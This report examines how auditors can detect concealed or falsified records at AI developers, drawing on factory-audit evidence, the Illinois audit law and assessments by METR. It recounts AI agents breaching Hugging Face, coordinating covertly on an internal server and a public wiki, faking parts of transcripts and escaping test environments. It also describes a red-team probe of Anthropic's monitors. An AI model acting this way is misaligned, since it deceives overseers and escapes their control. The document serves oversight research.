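# Detecting concealed records in pre-announced third-party audits of AI developers

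## What is a second set of records, and why does advance notice matter?

In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a firm's claims and practices against a standard, using information the firm does not publish. Accountants audit company accounts this way, and private inspection firms audit clothing factories for the brands that buy from them. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have also begun to let in outside assessors, though so far only briefly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such checks should become routine and cover the whole company, including the AI systems it uses only internally and how it makes decisions about safety.

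The firm under audit supplies most of what the auditor sees. If it knows when the auditor will come, it has time to prepare. Much of that preparation is harmless, such as finding files and clearing diaries, but a dishonest firm can also use the time to prepare a second set of records. These are records that it keeps or makes for the auditor, and that contradict or omit parts of the records it actually uses. For example, a factory might pay its workers from one wage ledger and show inspectors another that lists no Sunday work.

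### How much notice a firm gets

The usual terms for how much notice an auditor gives come from social-compliance audits, which are private inspections of a factory or farm against a code on pay, hours, safety and child or forced labour. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) describes three kinds. In an announced audit the factory knows the dates, in a semi-announced audit it knows only the window within which the auditor will come, and in an unannounced audit it has no warning. The same terms fit AI developers, so an audit is announced if the developer agrees to receive assessors on 1 March and semi-announced if it agrees to a visit sometime in the spring.

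Human Rights Watch concluded that announced and semi-announced audits both raise the risk of false documents and coached workers. It drew on earlier research and on interviews with garment workers, 20 current or former auditors, and 23 suppliers and brand representatives. This is good evidence of how firms use advance notice, but weak evidence of how often they use it this way. Several auditors described consultants who prepare factories for inspection by manipulating records and coaching workers on their answers. A factory that lacks the skill to deceive an auditor can therefore hire a consultant, if it has enough warning.

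### Error and deception

A gap in the records can be an error, in which case the people who answer the auditor believe what they are saying. It is deception only if someone knows the truth and acts to make the auditor believe something false.

Events at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show how large a gap an honest account can have. In July 2026, some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. One internal team saw some of this activity in late May. When the server failed in early July and OpenAI opened a security incident, the leaders of the response did not know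 about the message board. If an auditor had asked them for a full account the next day, they would have given an incomplete one in good faith. This is OpenAI's own account, and an innocent explanation suits the company, but in any large organisation it is common for one team to know something that another does not.

A list of incidents can also omit something because of how the company defines its terms. In a separate episode, OpenAI's agents filled a little-used German wiki with thousands of messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning that the agents had departed from what people intended, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. A list of "security incidents" could therefore leave out the wiki and still be accurate by the company's own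 definition. An auditor who asks for a list also needs the definition used to compile it and the date the company adopted that definition. A definition that the company narrowed after learning the audit date deserves more suspicion than one it has used for a year.

Most audits do not claim to distinguish honest gaps from deliberate ones. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can rule out substantive deception only at AAL-4. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1 and judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

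### Three forms of concealment

Firms conceal things from auditors in three main ways, and a test that exposes one of them may miss the others entirely.

A firm may keep false records all year round. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that some suppliers in Pakistan hire consultants to run double books for retirement benefits and insurance. A surprise visit achieves little by itself in such cases, because the false ledger is always ready. But the firm still needs accurate information to operate, so a true record, or at least a person who remembers the facts, nearly always exists. Someone must know the hours actually worked to pay the wages, just as an engineer must know what actually broke to fix it.

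Omission is simpler. The firm hands over only genuine records and withholds others. This takes very little notice, perhaps only the few hours between the auditor's request and the delivery of the files. Checking whether the documents are authentic won't reveal the omission, because they all are. A former brand representative told Human Rights Watch that auditors who have a day or two in a factory will probably see only what the management brings them. Those documents may give no sign that anything is missing.

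Staging means changing what people do, or what is on view, for the visit. Factories have unlocked fire doors for the day and kept under-age workers out of sight. An AI developer could assign extra staff to watch its agents during the week of the audit, or show the auditor a more cautious model than the one its own engineers use. The records of that week might be entirely truthful. Of the three forms, staging depends most on notice, so it is the one an unannounced visit is most likely to catch. An auditor who must come on a fixed date can still ask for evidence from the weeks before and after.

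Strictly speaking, a second set of records consists only of false records and omissions. In practice, a firm may also need staging, because a clean log is hard to believe if the auditor can see staff struggling with a problem it omits.

### Why a false account is hard to keep consistent

Auditors can detect a false account by comparing it with other traces of the same events, because the firm does not control all of those traces. A factory that deletes Sunday shifts from its time cards has also used electricity on Sundays, sent out lorries and served lunches. Each of these left a record, and other companies hold some of those records. To avoid detection, the factory has to find and alter every one, because the auditor needs to find only one that does not fit.

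Honest records can also conflict, because clocks drift and tired people type the wrong date, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but seldom proof of concealment. Five reports that a firm generates from one database will match whether or not the database is accurate, so they count as only one trace. Traces also disappear over time, for example when a company deletes its chat messages after 90 days. An auditor's ability to detect concealed records therefore depends on how many independent traces survive until the audit, and how many of those the firm can't alter or delete.

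### An invented example: the list of 40 incidents

Suppose an AI developer says it logs and reviews every serious incident involving its internal AI agents. An auditor arrives on a date agreed two months earlier, and the developer hands over a list of 40 incidents, each with a short review attached. The auditor wants to know whether the list is complete.

The company is imaginary, but the setting is realistic. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them outside the company. The number is also plausible. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a study that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the study documented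 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or making up results.

A different threshold gives a very different total. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, many of them from internal safety tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The two figures are compatible because the first covers a few selected cases and the second apparently includes everything that needed a look. The imaginary developer's claim can likewise leave out many incidents, depending on how the developer defines "serious".

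Now suppose that one night in March an agent obtained a password that it should not have had and used it to reach a restricted server. The incident is missing from the list. It would still have left traces elsewhere:

| Trace | What it might hold | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to on-call staff | The time of the alarm, the system concerned and the engineer who answered | The outside company that runs the paging service |
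| Code changes | A hurried repair, its date and a colleague's comments on it | Engineers with copies of the code on their own machines |
| Chat | Questions and guesses from the first few hours | The chat supplier, and the memories of those who took part |
| Calendars | An urgent meeting the next morning, and a review a week later | Everyone who received the invitation |
| Computing bills | A training run that stopped early, or the cost of rebuilding a server | The cloud provider, if the developer rents its machines |

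None of these traces is conclusive. Engineers repair code in a hurry for many reasons, and a training run may stop because of a typing error. An alert, a repair and an urgent meeting within the same twelve hours are harder to explain away. To hide the incident thoroughly, the developer has to deal with all five traces, and do the same for every other incident it leaves out.

To find an event left off the list, the auditor has to start with the alerts or the bills and check whether each event that looks serious is among the 40 entries. An auditor who started with the list could spend a month confirming that every entry happened as described and still learn nothing about an omitted event.

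The Hugging Face breach left traces of several of these kinds. OpenAI's timeline lists a server outage on 4 July and a rebuild by 8 July, when OpenAI also told JFrog, the company behind Artifactory, about a flaw in its software. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. By then JFrog and Hugging Face held dated evidence that OpenAI could not have altered, and Hugging Face had published its evidence before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

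### Has an AI developer ever done this?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI developer keeping a second set of records for an auditor. The closest incident on the public record is the German wiki episode, which falls well short of that.

Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found the agents' messages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, and that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. Reuters broke the story in early September, in a report that also ran as NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI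 Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the report appeared, and denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation.

This was a failure to tell the public, but nothing in it shows a false record or a doctored list. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises that summer by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI had set the terms, which covered roughly the week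 of the Hugging Face breach. They did not cover the wiki, so its absence from METR's findings does not show that OpenAI withheld anything it had agreed to provide.

Critics have also pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a member of Congress asking what the company was hiding. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. The dispute may well make other employees slower to talk to an auditor, but it is not evidence of a second set of records.

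The wiki is more useful as an illustration of the consistency principle. The decisive trace was on a public website, where OpenAI could neither delete it nor stop strangers from reading it. But such traces often don't identify who left them. Volunteers later found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that they could not link most of the new sites to any company. An auditor inside the company responsible could make that link by matching the dates of the agents' messages to the company's own computing records.

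The lack of a known case is weak evidence that AI developers are honest with their auditors, because few audits have taken place and none was designed to catch a determined liar. If, hypothetically, half of the firms in ten audits deceived the auditor, and each auditor had a one in ten chance of noticing a deception, each audit would have a 5 per cent chance of exposing one. The chance that all ten audits would expose nothing is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The lack of a known case is therefore consistent with either widespread deception or none.

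Evidence about how firms deceive auditors, and how auditors catch them, has to come from industries with a longer history of inspection than AI. Regulators and private auditors have visited factories, mines, drug plants and banks for decades, often enough for researchers to count what they found. One study that Human Rights Watch cites drew on 21,041 social-audit reports. Not all of this evidence will carry over, because an AI developer keeps nearly all its records as software, which a few engineers with the right permissions can filter or rewrite in an afternoon. But the same software also generates thousands of logs, copies and bills, far more than a factory clerk had to keep consistent.

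## What can auditors of AI developers see today, and how much notice do they give?

In 2026, outside assessors saw what an AI developer agreed to show them, on dates the developer had accepted beforehand. In July of that year, Illinois passed the first US law requiring developers to hire an auditor, and the required audits do not begin until January 2028.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

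Each of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, the developer must also retain an independent auditor every year. Under section 10(d), the auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and a ban on false statements.

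The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in section 15, so it falls outside the audit. The auditor can still examine incidents, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. But the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four kinds require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests meant to provoke such deception. An agent that used a stray password to reach a restricted server, as in the invented example of the 40 incidents, would probably not qualify, so a developer with many such cases could truthfully tell the auditor that it had no critical safety incidents.

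The Act requires the developer to provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything it published with redactions. This right is broad, but the Act names nobody to settle disputes over what is necessary, and an auditor cannot ask for a document without knowing that it exists. The Act refers only to materials, not to staff interviews or direct access to the developer's systems, although it requires the auditor to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which could come to include both.

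The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The Illinois General Assembly listed restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, along with confidentiality terms and a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises. Such rules have a legitimate purpose, since a leaked description of a company's defences would help a thief, but they also make it harder to compare records over time. Suppose a developer deletes an entry from its incident log between an auditor's visits in March and October. An auditor who kept a copy of the March log would notice, but one relying on memory probably would not.

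The Act has no provision on unannounced visits. A developer could agree to them in its contract with the auditor, but it has no duty to do so. Because the developer hires the auditor and can require it to read records on site, the developer will normally know the audit date in advance. It also has almost 18 months between the Act's signing and the first audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit beforehand to find and fix problems. This is sensible advice, but a dishonest developer could use the trial to learn which records auditors ask for.

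The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The description of methods could show whether the auditor drew its own samples or relied on files the developer selected. However, the Act does not require the auditor to report how much notice it gave or which requests the developer refused. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

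Section 10(f) forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban appears to cover lies to an auditor, since it is not limited to public statements. Leaving a file out of a folder is less clearly covered, unless the omission makes something else the developer said misleading.

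The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act does not specifically list withholding a document from the auditor as a punishable act. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the required access is not the audit the Act requires, but nobody has tested that argument. The Act also protects certain employees who report violations to state or federal authorities, or to colleagues with power to act, but it does not protect reports to the auditor.

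These provisions come from the enrolled text of the Illinois bill, the version sent to the governor. The earlier engrossed version has the same wording on audits, false statements and penalties.

### Other laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require similar frameworks and reports. DLA Piper says that neither law requires an outside audit, and that California, like Illinois, protects whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act does not.

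All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents. Levi and colleagues give the deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A report filed within 72 hours could help an auditor because it records the developer's account early and leaves a copy that the developer does not control. But Illinois exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so an auditor might have to get them from the developer. To use them as an independent check, the auditor would need the state's cooperation.

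Two members of Congress have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper says the draft would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The Illinois Act already allows a developer to comply by following a federal law instead, if the state designates that law as having equivalent incident reporting and audits.

In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Such testing is narrower than an audit of the company's records. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can also demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate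 the model, if necessary through its source code. Neither article provides for unannounced visits to the developer's offices.

### Questionnaires and documents

For now, auditors' access depends mainly on what developers offer. Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still test models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. These evaluators can see how the model responds, but not the developer's incident logs, internal systems or staff discussions.

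METR got further in early 2026, when it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this work, which led to its May study of the four companies. METR also sent them a detailed questionnaire asking what their models could do and how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

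A questionnaire gives the company complete notice, because the company sees every question before answering. Some of METR's evidence was the companies' own statements, for instance that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. METR could check some claims about the models' abilities by testing the models, but it had no comparable way to check an account of what had happened on an internal server. Sending similar questions to four competitors offers one safeguard, since an auditor can ask why one company reports no incidents when the other three report dozens. The company then has to explain the discrepancy, which may be due to an innocent difference in definitions.

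METR has also reviewed individual documents, including part of an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR. The internal review is potentially the most revealing of these sources. Employees may be franker when criticising a report for colleagues than when answering an outsider, provided they did not expect the outsider to read the criticism.

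### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and tested some of the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning one in which an outside evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's.

The researcher played a misbehaving agent and found gaps in the monitoring, including several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Some would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a remote evaluator would probably have missed them. However, METR said the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

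The pilot shows that auditors with direct access can uncover facts that contradict a company's description of its own safeguards, even when the description is sincere. It is much weaker evidence about concealed records, because the researcher tested the software and not the paperwork around it. Charnock and colleagues note that METR did not report any assessment of what happened after a monitor raised an alarm. An auditor looking for a missing incident would need to know whether someone reviewed the alarm, how quickly, and whether it was recorded in the official log.

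The visit was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Advance notice probably mattered less than it would for a review of files. Anthropic could have tightened its monitoring for three weeks, but only by changing software that its engineers used every day, which is much harder than editing an incident log and normally leaves a dated history.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research came closer to an audit of records. OpenAI and the assessors agreed on seven questions on 29 July. According to METR, these covered:

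- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The assessors could therefore establish a lot about what the agents had done, but it was not their job to find out which employees had known about it, or when, which is where an auditor who suspected concealment would have started.

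The first visit began on the evening of the agreement, so OpenAI had very little formal notice. But it had already been working on the incident for more than a week. The assessors had no direct access to the relevant data on OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to request datasets, and OpenAI decided which data to provide. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers investigating the incident. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

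For the first two visits, the assessors worked with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning) that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI invited the assessors back and supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. The work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Even an honest company needs time between visits to assemble data, as OpenAI apparently did, but a dishonest one could use that time to remove whatever the assessors' questions had shown to be dangerous to it.

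The assessors tested the transcripts for completeness by starting from traces of events and checking whether the main record contained them. They took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted on their message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this, METR estimated that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

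The test was likely to detect large gaps but could easily miss small ones. About 1,200 agents used the board, so if a company withheld the transcript of one agent that had posted an average number of messages, a random sample of 100 messages would have only about an 8 per cent chance of including any from that agent. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so a company in its position could in principle have removed an event from both. Nothing in METR's report suggests that OpenAI did so, and METR described the company as forthcoming.

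The assessors had only OpenAI's word for some matters. They saw a single transcript from before 6 July, when a wipe removed earlier records, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding days. They had better evidence for when the attack ended, because Hugging Face independently reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, the date OpenAI had given for the last meaningful attack.

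Unlike factory inspectors, auditors of AI developers also have to deal with records that AI agents have falsified. METR estimated that agents had faked small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. There was so much text that the assessors relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in this analysis but could not rule them out. In a routine audit, a company that supplies both the records and the tool for reading them could influence the result through either.

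### Promises of employee-like access

Both companies have since promised more access. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. The summer investigation did not meet that standard, since an OpenAI employee studying the incident would not normally have to ask for each dataset.

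A team with permanent access would have no arrival date, so a company could not put on a display for one week and then return to normal. The company would still learn what interested the team from each request. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the evaluators' presence may lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Even an employee's access has limits, since the leaders of OpenAI's own response in July did not know about the agents' message board.

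Charnock and colleagues discuss four ways to time a visit where continuous assessment is not yet possible: whenever the developer agrees to one, on a fixed schedule, after a defined event such as a serious incident, or whenever the evaluator chooses. The Anthropic pilot took place because Anthropic agreed to it. The OpenAI investigation followed an incident, but it also needed OpenAI's consent. A fixed schedule would give the developer less control over whether an assessment happens, but would also give the developer a date to prepare for.

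In their version of an unannounced visit, evaluators arrive on an unknown day within an agreed period, which makes the visit semi-announced. They doubt that a visit with no warning would be easy to arrange, because the developer may have to vet the evaluators, prepare secure laptops, arrange supervision and perhaps pause a large training run. But much of this could happen months earlier. For example, a developer could vet ten evaluators and issue their laptops in January, and the evaluators could then choose any day before June.

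### How much assurance these audits give

For each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), Brundage and colleagues set out what access an audit needs, how long it takes and what it would still miss. They called their cost figures loose and highly uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
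| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across several teams | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
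| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any decision; all relevant staff; continuing access to internal messages about safety | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

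Brundage and colleagues say that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are "less likely" to detect fraud than error. In more detail, they describe an AAL-1 auditor as taking the company's statements largely at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor as assuming that the company is not actively deceiving them. A clean report at either level therefore cannot show that the company is honest. An AAL-2 audit can still expose careless deception. It should reveal, for instance, whether a company published only its favourable test results or ignored its own policy in an area the auditor examined.

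Brundage and colleagues call for regular unannounced visits only at AAL-4, where they also call for short-notice interviews. At AAL-3, auditors rely mainly on staying for years and monitoring systems continuously. Anyone who believes the company would exploit every chance to cheat should not depend on an AAL-3 result when the stakes are very high.

METR's questionnaire was unusually broad, but it belongs at AAL-1 for finding concealed records because METR depended on the companies for their internal history. The Anthropic pilot is harder to place. The researcher's access to one set of monitoring tools was at least as deep as AAL-2 requires, but one person spent three weeks on part of one safeguard, which provides little evidence about the rest of the company. The OpenAI investigation also used several kinds of evidence from the AAL-2 list, including logs, information about a past incident,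 and interviews, but it lasted six days instead of months and covered a single event within limits that OpenAI had agreed to. Both visits remain at AAL-1 as evidence about either company as a whole.

The Illinois audits could be AAL-1 or AAL-2. The required assessment of internal controls and the right to necessary materials suggest AAL-2. But the Act sets no minimum duration and does not expressly require interviews or samples of logs, so an auditor might meet its terms by spending a few weeks reviewing the documents the developer provides.

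Amodei's promise of ongoing access resembles AAL-3 in duration. To reach that level, the outside team would also need authority to examine any system or decision. Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company fund the team.

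## How often do inspected factories deceive their auditors?

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from factories, because clothing brands have commissioned announced audits of their suppliers for about three decades. In the biggest data set, 45 per cent of audits rested on unreliable or falsified information. This figure is broader than a rate of cheating because it includes unreliable information as well as falsified information, though campaigners often quote it as one.

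### The 40,458 audits

The figure comes from a Cornell University team led by Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations. The team spent two years persuading clothing companies, suppliers and other groups to share their data, and signed non-disclosure agreements to get it. The researchers examined 40,458 audits conducted over seven years and summarised the results in The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'* gives the years as 2011 to 2017 and says an unnamed "leading auditing company" supplied the data.

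China and India account for 31,652 of the audits, or 78 per cent, and more than half of those relied on falsified or unreliable information. If the overall rate was 45 per cent, the rate across all other countries combined was at most about 30 per cent. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects China and India, although the Toronto Star also puts Ethiopia above 50 per cent among clothing factories. For clothing factories alone, the overall rate was slightly lower. *Seeing double?*, by SLCP, an industry body that runs a shared factory assessment, cites Kuruvilla's figure of 41.1 per cent of more than 15,000 audits.

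The team's summary puts falsified and unreliable information in a single category. An auditor might distrust a payroll that nobody forged because three months of it are missing or the manager cannot explain it. The rate of outright falsification is therefore probably below 45 per cent, but the summary does not show how far below.

There is some evidence that deception makes up a large part of the category. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless record-keeping should make a factory look worse about as often as better, whereas records faked to pass an audit will nearly always make it look better. But this pattern could also come partly from how the auditors sorted the audits. If they distrusted records because the hours looked too good, the unreliable group would show short hours whether or not the records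 were faked.

Audit results also vary a good deal for reasons that may be unrelated to deception. Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) describes a supplier of the shoe company New Balance whose scores ranged from 5 to 87 out of 100 across 13 assessments in three years. The scores alone cannot show whether conditions changed that much, the assessors differed, or the factory prepared better for some visits than for others.

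More recent figures come from ELEVATE, an audit firm that now belongs to the inspection company LRQA. Portfolio Adviser reports that only 38 per cent of its audits in China in the second half of 2022 gave an accurate picture of the factory, compared with just over half in India. ELEVATE named deception as a contributing factor, but the pandemic had also made sites harder to reach and pushed buyers towards remote audits and questionnaires. Travel had resumed by the first half of 2024, but LRQA (2024) said that audit transparency declined again in that period, and StrategicRISK reports that scores worsened in at least 75 of the regions LRQA covers. LRQA has a commercial reason to publicise such a decline, because it sells risk data to the companies that would worry about it.

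### Few serious findings, even in the reliable audits

The Cornell team still had a large sample after setting aside the audits it distrusted. The abstract of a chapter by Jinsun Bae in Kuruvilla's book refers to more than 20,000 reliable audits from many industries. These are apparently the 21,041 reports that Human Rights Watch cites as recording few violations. They averaged fewer than 0.1 findings of forced labour each, and that average had been falling since 2016.

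Forced labour might really have been that rare in these factories. One or two days might also be too short to find it, as Kuruvilla suggested, or some factories might have deceived their auditors so well that their audits were counted as reliable. The last possibility matters most for the 45 per cent figure, because successful deception would lower the measured rate.

### Smaller counts

Several other organisations have tried to count deception, and their results look alike at first. Most of these figures appear in Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by an American nonprofit that investigates labour abuse in supply chains. They are percentages of different things:

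| Who counted, and when | Percentage of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell team, 2011 to 2017 | Audits in the data set | 45% relied on unreliable or falsified information |
| Fair Labor Association, 2010 | Suppliers it audited that year | 40% presented fake wage records |
| Survey of auditors, 2018 | 203 auditors from 16 countries | 40% described meeting workers who seemed coached |
| Impactt and the C&A Foundation, 2016 | Workers surveyed at 18 clothing factories in Myanmar | 20% said they had been told to hide children during inspections |

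The survey of auditors is the easiest to misread. An experienced auditor has visited many factories and would answer yes after meeting coached workers in just one of them. If coaching were visible in only 1 per cent of audits, an auditor who had done 50 would still have about a 40 per cent chance of having seen it. The survey shows that auditors commonly encounter coaching at some point in their careers, but it is weak evidence of how often a given factory coaches its workers.

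The Fair Labor Association's figure comes closest to a count of second sets of records, because it concerns fake documents that suppliers handed over. The association could count only the fakes it recognised, so the true share among those suppliers was probably higher. But the figure covers a single year, and the association did not choose the suppliers to represent factories in general.

Factories supplying large brands have also falsified records, even when the brand was as rich and closely watched as Apple. *Crisis of Confidence* (Coca, 2022) describes a series of 2012 reports that found falsified records, excessive overtime and crowded dormitories at the Chinese factories of Foxconn, a key Apple supplier.

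Faking records also takes little time. According to the South China Morning Post, some consultants in China who prepare factories for audits have software that can produce papers for a whole team of plausible workers in 90 seconds. Riles (2021), in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, calls Kuruvilla's section on this consulting trade one of the most compelling in his book.

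### What workers told Transparentem

Transparentem's report is more useful than percentages for understanding what factories hide and how, because its investigators spoke to workers away from the factory, in their own languages and without their employers' knowledge. They interviewed hundreds of workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar from 2016 onwards. They found evidence of at least one form of deception at most of the nearly 20 clothing factories and spinning mills in the report.

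The investigators did not set out to measure deception and had no standard questions about it. Many interviews never touched on audits, and the subject often came up while workers were discussing something else. Some workers had not noticed deception that their colleagues described. Readers therefore cannot calculate a rate of deception from the report, but they have less reason to dismiss its accounts as the product of leading questions.

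Factories and recruiters most often hid teenagers working illegal hours or in dangerous jobs, and fees that migrants had paid to get their jobs. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said that young colleagues hid or stayed away during audits. The young workers waited in dormitories, toilets, a pump room and a cellar, for anywhere from ten minutes to eight hours. *Uncovering Audit Deception*, by Transparentem analyst Broach (2022), describes how managers at an Indian mill locked a 14-year-old in a room with other teenagers until the auditors had gone. One young worker in Myanmar said her manager put her on night shifts because auditors came only in daylight. This would work even if the factory didn't know the audit date in advance.

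One Indian factory had a literal second set of records, medical and dental certificates that it used as proof that its workers were adults. Transparentem gathered more than 150 of them. At one of the factory's facilities, all but one of the workers interviewed were one to four years younger than the age on their certificate. A girl hired at 15 had a certificate giving her age as 19, and said the factory had never taken her to a doctor or dentist. The investigators compared the certificates with school records, other identity documents and the accounts of former managers. The company denied that it had tried to mislead auditors.

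An auditor who asked that factory for proof of age would have received a complete and tidy file, and checking it against a government database might not have helped. Factories must register their workers for state insurance, and several factories belonging to three of four Indian manufacturing groups appeared to have false birth dates in those records. The dates were one to six years earlier than those on workers' school certificates or genuine identity cards. An outside body's records are a weak check if it simply stores what it is told. The school certificates were better evidence because schools had written them before the children had any reason to seem older.

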